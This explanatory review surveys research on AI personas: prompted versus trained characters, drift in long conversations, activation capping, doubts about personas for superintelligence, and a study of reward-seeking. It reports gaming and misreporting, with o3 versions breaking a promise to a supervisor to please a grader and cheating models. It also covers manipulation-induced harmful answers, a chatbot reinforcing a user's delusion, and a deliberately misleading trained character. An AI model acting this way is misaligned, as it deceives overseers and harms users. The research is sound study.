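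Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the assigned personas. With a system prompt it reached a depth of only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. It rarely refused questions about its identity, but kept answering them as the ordinary assistant. Even the Marie Curie persona stayed shallow, so the resistance was not just a reaction to villains. Berczi and colleagues suspect Anthropic's character training is responsible. This is plausible, but they had no version of Haiku without that training for comparison.

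Most combinations had only eight responses per question, so a single response can move the result for that question by 12.5 percentage points. The error estimates also leave out differences between training runs. When the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones, one effect fell from 0.94 to 0.55 and another from 0.80 to zero. The published scores use the open questions. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned nearly identical depth scores and scored the system prompt's value drift at 0.58 instead of 0.64.

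### Trained characters under pressure

*Open Character Training* ranks the methods in the opposite order. The study trained three small models to adopt eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, and compared them with the same characters produced by system prompts and by steering the models' internal activity.

They then gave each version 500 ordinary requests, each with one of eight instructions to drop any role-play and answer as itself. A classifier, a small program trained on the characters' normal answers, predicted which character had written each reply. They counted a character as having held up if the prediction was still correct.

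Prompted characters often reverted to the standard helpful assistant. Steering worked much better than prompting on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. Trained characters held up best on average.

The last stage of training, in which the model learns from its own reflections and conversations with itself, clearly improved results in another test. The original model answered a question in its usual manner, and the trained model then had to continue after the user asked for more. The classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed characters and false guesses, was between 0.86 and 0.95 with the full training, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 without the last stage. This test did not include prompted characters.

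However, the classifier mostly measures voice. It can recognise sarcasm or rhyme, but it doesn't check whether a loving assistant gives safer advice. In one example, five trained versions of Llama respond to a question about buying steroids, and all decline, each in its own style.

The malicious character provides better evidence that training can change the content of a model's answers, at least for the worse. Its constitution called for plausible but misleading answers. After training, Llama's score on TruthfulQA fell from 45.9% to 34.1% and its score on MMLU fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell further, from 54.7% to 35.6%, but its MMLU score barely changed.

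### Model size or a different test

A reader of Personascope noted that it conflicts with *Open Character Training* and asked whether model size was the reason, since a 70-billion-parameter model may follow a system prompt much better than an 8-billion-parameter one. Size could be part of the reason, because the trained characters all ran on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the deepest prompted personas ran on GPT-4.1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, so their results don't compare prompting with training on a small model.

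Both studies applied similar pressure by telling the model to stop playing a role, but they measured different things afterwards. Personascope includes direct questions about who the model is, while the classifier tested answers on other topics for a character's style. A prompted Voldemort might pass the identity questions and still give a fairly ordinary answer about cooking. Voldemort is also easier to prompt than a "nonchalant assistant", because a large model has been trained on a great deal of text about him, while the assistant has no biography.

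The training also differed, and this may matter most. Personascope's tag-dependent version learned from harmless facts about the character, and the ordinary fine-tuning seems to have been similarly narrow. *Open Character Training* used much broader training, with 12,000 transcripts in the last stage alone. The results don't contradict each other, since a strong prompt can beat narrow training and still lose to broad training.

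Nobody has yet applied both kinds of training and the same prompts to a small and a large model from one family. Until someone does, the resistance of Claude Haiku 4.5 is only a hint that trained characters can also withstand prompts on commercial models.

### A trained character at work

A follow-up test in May 2026 evaluated ten of the published characters outside chat. Each model received a task and a list of software tools, then called tools and read simulated results until it sent an email. The test applied the original study's classifier to the email's text. Random guessing would score about 0.09.

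| What the classifier judged | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Chat answers, full character training | 0.86–0.94 |
| Emails, full character training | 0.29–0.55 |
| Emails, without the last stage of training | 0.18–0.26 |
| Emails, no character training | about chance |

Training still helped, but much of the character disappeared. Some of the loss may be appropriate, because even a sarcastic assistant should probably write a straight business email. The classifier was also trained on chat answers, so it may be worse at classifying emails. To separate the causes, the tester asked the models to draft the same emails without tools. Most of the drop came from the tool-using setup, and a smaller part came from the email format.

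The test shows a risk in training the hospital's chatbot only on sample conversations with patients. The chatbot might be careful in conversation but less careful when it books appointments or writes to a family doctor. The obvious precaution is to include those tasks when training and testing the chatbot. The test had no prompted characters, so it doesn't show that a prompt would have done better.

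### Long conversations

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested prompted characters on seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers inserted test questions at ten points in each conversation.

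The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted help with tasks. The models' personality scores moved away from the characters' scores and towards those of the same models without a persona. The conversations fit well within the models' input limits, so the prompt had not been cut off.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed cause of persona drift, attention decay, in which the system prompt loses influence as other text accumulates. It also cites an experiment in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds.

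Fading made these characters safer. At the start, models with a persona refused fewer harmful requests than the same models without one, but the difference shrank as the conversation went on, probably because these models had a well-trained default to return to. But the hospital plans to put a careful persona on a model with little safety training, so the same fading would take the chatbot back towards an unsafe default.

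Professional personas also become less consistent under deliberate pressure. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (2026) scored three of them for consistency while a simulated user tried several forms of manipulation. All three scored above 0.80 under little pressure, but under greater pressure the healthcare assistant fell to 0.61, the financial adviser to 0.64 and the customer support agent to 0.67. Most of the decline was in tone, but the healthcare assistant also gave a distressed user something close to a diagnosis, which its instructions prohibited.

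The default Assistant that training produces can drift too. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in *ContextEcho*, using long recorded work sessions, mostly in programming. They copied the state of one session at several points and asked 23 models an unrelated question, such as what their favourite programming language was. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but choose Python and explain why after a long stretch of debugging.

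Answers were scored from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant manner. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower than they did after meaningless filler of the same length. The change often appeared early and did not build up steadily.

Naming a favourite language is harmless, but in chats without tools the same histories also made models break formatting instructions and write much longer answers. A short reminder of the intended behaviour, with an example, restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. Control versions of the reminder suggest that it reset style in general, so its wording about identity may not matter much. The hospital could easily repeat its paragraph every few messages, but a return to the usual tone would not prove that the model was being as cautious as before.

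### Drift towards harm, and a way to limit it

Lu and colleagues looked for drift inside the model by measuring where its internal activity lay along the Assistant Axis, the line that runs from the default Assistant to characters very unlike it. Other models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The activity stayed close to the Assistant during help with coding and writing, but moved well away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness.

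Length was not the main factor. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, so a practical request could bring the model back. The message explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer.

Models rarely gave harmful answers near the Assistant end, and the correlation between distance from the Assistant and harmful answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. Distant characters were not always harmful, since an angel is about as far away as a demon. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B encouraged a user's growing belief that they had awakened a conscious AI, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. A frightened heart patient might also confide in the hospital's chatbot, so this kind of drift is more relevant than a favourite programming language.

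Lu and colleagues propose a remedy called activation capping, which stops the activity from moving too far from the Assistant. At chosen layers of the network, the program replaces the activity h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the activity lies at 3, the minimum is −2 and the program adds two units in the Assistant's direction. If the activity lies at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

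Capping reduced harmful answers to manipulative persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Without capping, those prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 36%. The researchers chose the settings partly by their results on the same kind of prompts, so the true reduction may be smaller.

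In replays of the worrying conversations, the capped models answered more cautiously and encouraged isolated users to seek out other people. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default character. They tested no reasoning or frontier models, and real users may behave differently from simulated ones. Capping requires access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital would have with an open model but not with most commercial ones.

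### Role models for a superintelligence

Some critics accept that personas work fairly well today and doubt that they will govern AI far more capable than any human. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, starts by assuming that the persona selection model is roughly right ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). Its argument runs as follows:

1. The training data contain no real superintelligence, so there is no such character for the model to select.
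2. Reinforcement learning would have to build the new abilities, and the model would have to extrapolate how its present character would use them.
3. People develop their values through a different process, by learning and reflecting over a lifetime.
4. A different process will probably lead to different values, and even a small difference could be disastrous in a system with that much power.

The essay compares such training to growing up on endless programming and maths problems while receiving heroin and electric shocks, which nobody would choose as a way to become wiser.

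*Taking the Training Wheels Off* (2026) makes a similar case using Atticus Finch, the principled lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Asking what Finch would do is a good guide to human problems, but nobody knows what he would do with superhuman abilities, or whether he would make a good god. The essay therefore proposes research on aligning models that have no good characters to copy.

In the discussion below the essay, the author raises a possible test in which researchers would train a model on values like those in the Old English poem *Beowulf*, then see whether a larger version worked out for itself that animal welfare matters. This is a good idea because people can recognise the answer they are looking for. But filtering the data would be very hard, since even ordinary textbooks mostly come from helpful authors.

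Defenders of personas reply that humans who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either, so the missing role model is a problem for every route to superintelligence. They add that developers alternate between training a model's abilities and training its character, so the model doesn't suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves, and its motives might persist as it improves. On this view, the danger is a character that was only pretending to be good and stops when it no longer needs human approval.

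Another reply is that a model could extrapolate Finch's values and way of reasoning instead of his actions. This would be easier if goodness were a natural category that very different minds tend to discover. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* treats the existing evidence for that as weak. Emergent misalignment, for example, may only reflect that people who plant security holes in code tend to be unpleasant in other ways.

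The most practical reply is that personas may not need to reach that far. If they can produce trustworthy AI researchers of about human ability, those researchers could work on the harder problem. The training data contain careful, honest scientists. However, people would still have to judge whether the solution was sound. The researchers' good character would also have to last through long stretches of work with tools, where the small trained models lost much of theirs.

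The critics make a strong case that models that behave well today may not do so when they are much more capable. Their prediction that personas will fail has weaker support, because knowing that values develop differently isn't enough to predict how much they will differ. The defenders, however, can't cite a character that has held up through such a large increase in ability.

### Learning to please the grader

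Reinforcement learning raises a more immediate problem that researchers can already measure. During training, an automated grader scores the model's work. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers want, or by learning what the grader rewards and doing that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader:

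1. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and research papers, which said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They wrote a matching set that reversed the two preferences.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

The grader's preference was not stated in a prompt, since the model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. Two copies were compared because a single copy might have become more honest just from reading about honesty in the documents.

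In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
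| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so 87% was roughly its normal rate. The 9% is more revealing because the documents in that case said that the leadership wanted the task finished and the grader wanted honesty, and the model nearly always did what the grader wanted.

The pattern also appeared in programming style, which involved no moral question. Across 14 tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users or the leadership, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests showed an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, adds that a cheating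 version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

These results support the critics' claim that reinforcement learning can itself introduce motives. They don't show that character training is useless against such motives, because the o3 versions had no safety training. The finding may also be compatible with the persona selection model, since people eager to please an examiner are a familiar human type. Anthropic itself wants to study how far that account depends on a model's size and training.

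More varied training may not solve the problem. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that variety makes reward-seeking more likely, presumably because guessing what the grader will reward works on every task, unlike a trick specific to one. Developers can also reward good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built training situations in health, science and education around traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. But a grader still has to score that conduct, and a model could learn to please that grader too.

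Reward-seeking also makes tests of character harder to trust. Personascope and most of the other tests of depth, reach and durability rely on a judge that scores answers, and a model that recognises the test could give answers that the judge will score highly. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend checking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release. A hospital that buys access to a commercial chatbot can't run the checks during training, because only the developer has the earlier versions.
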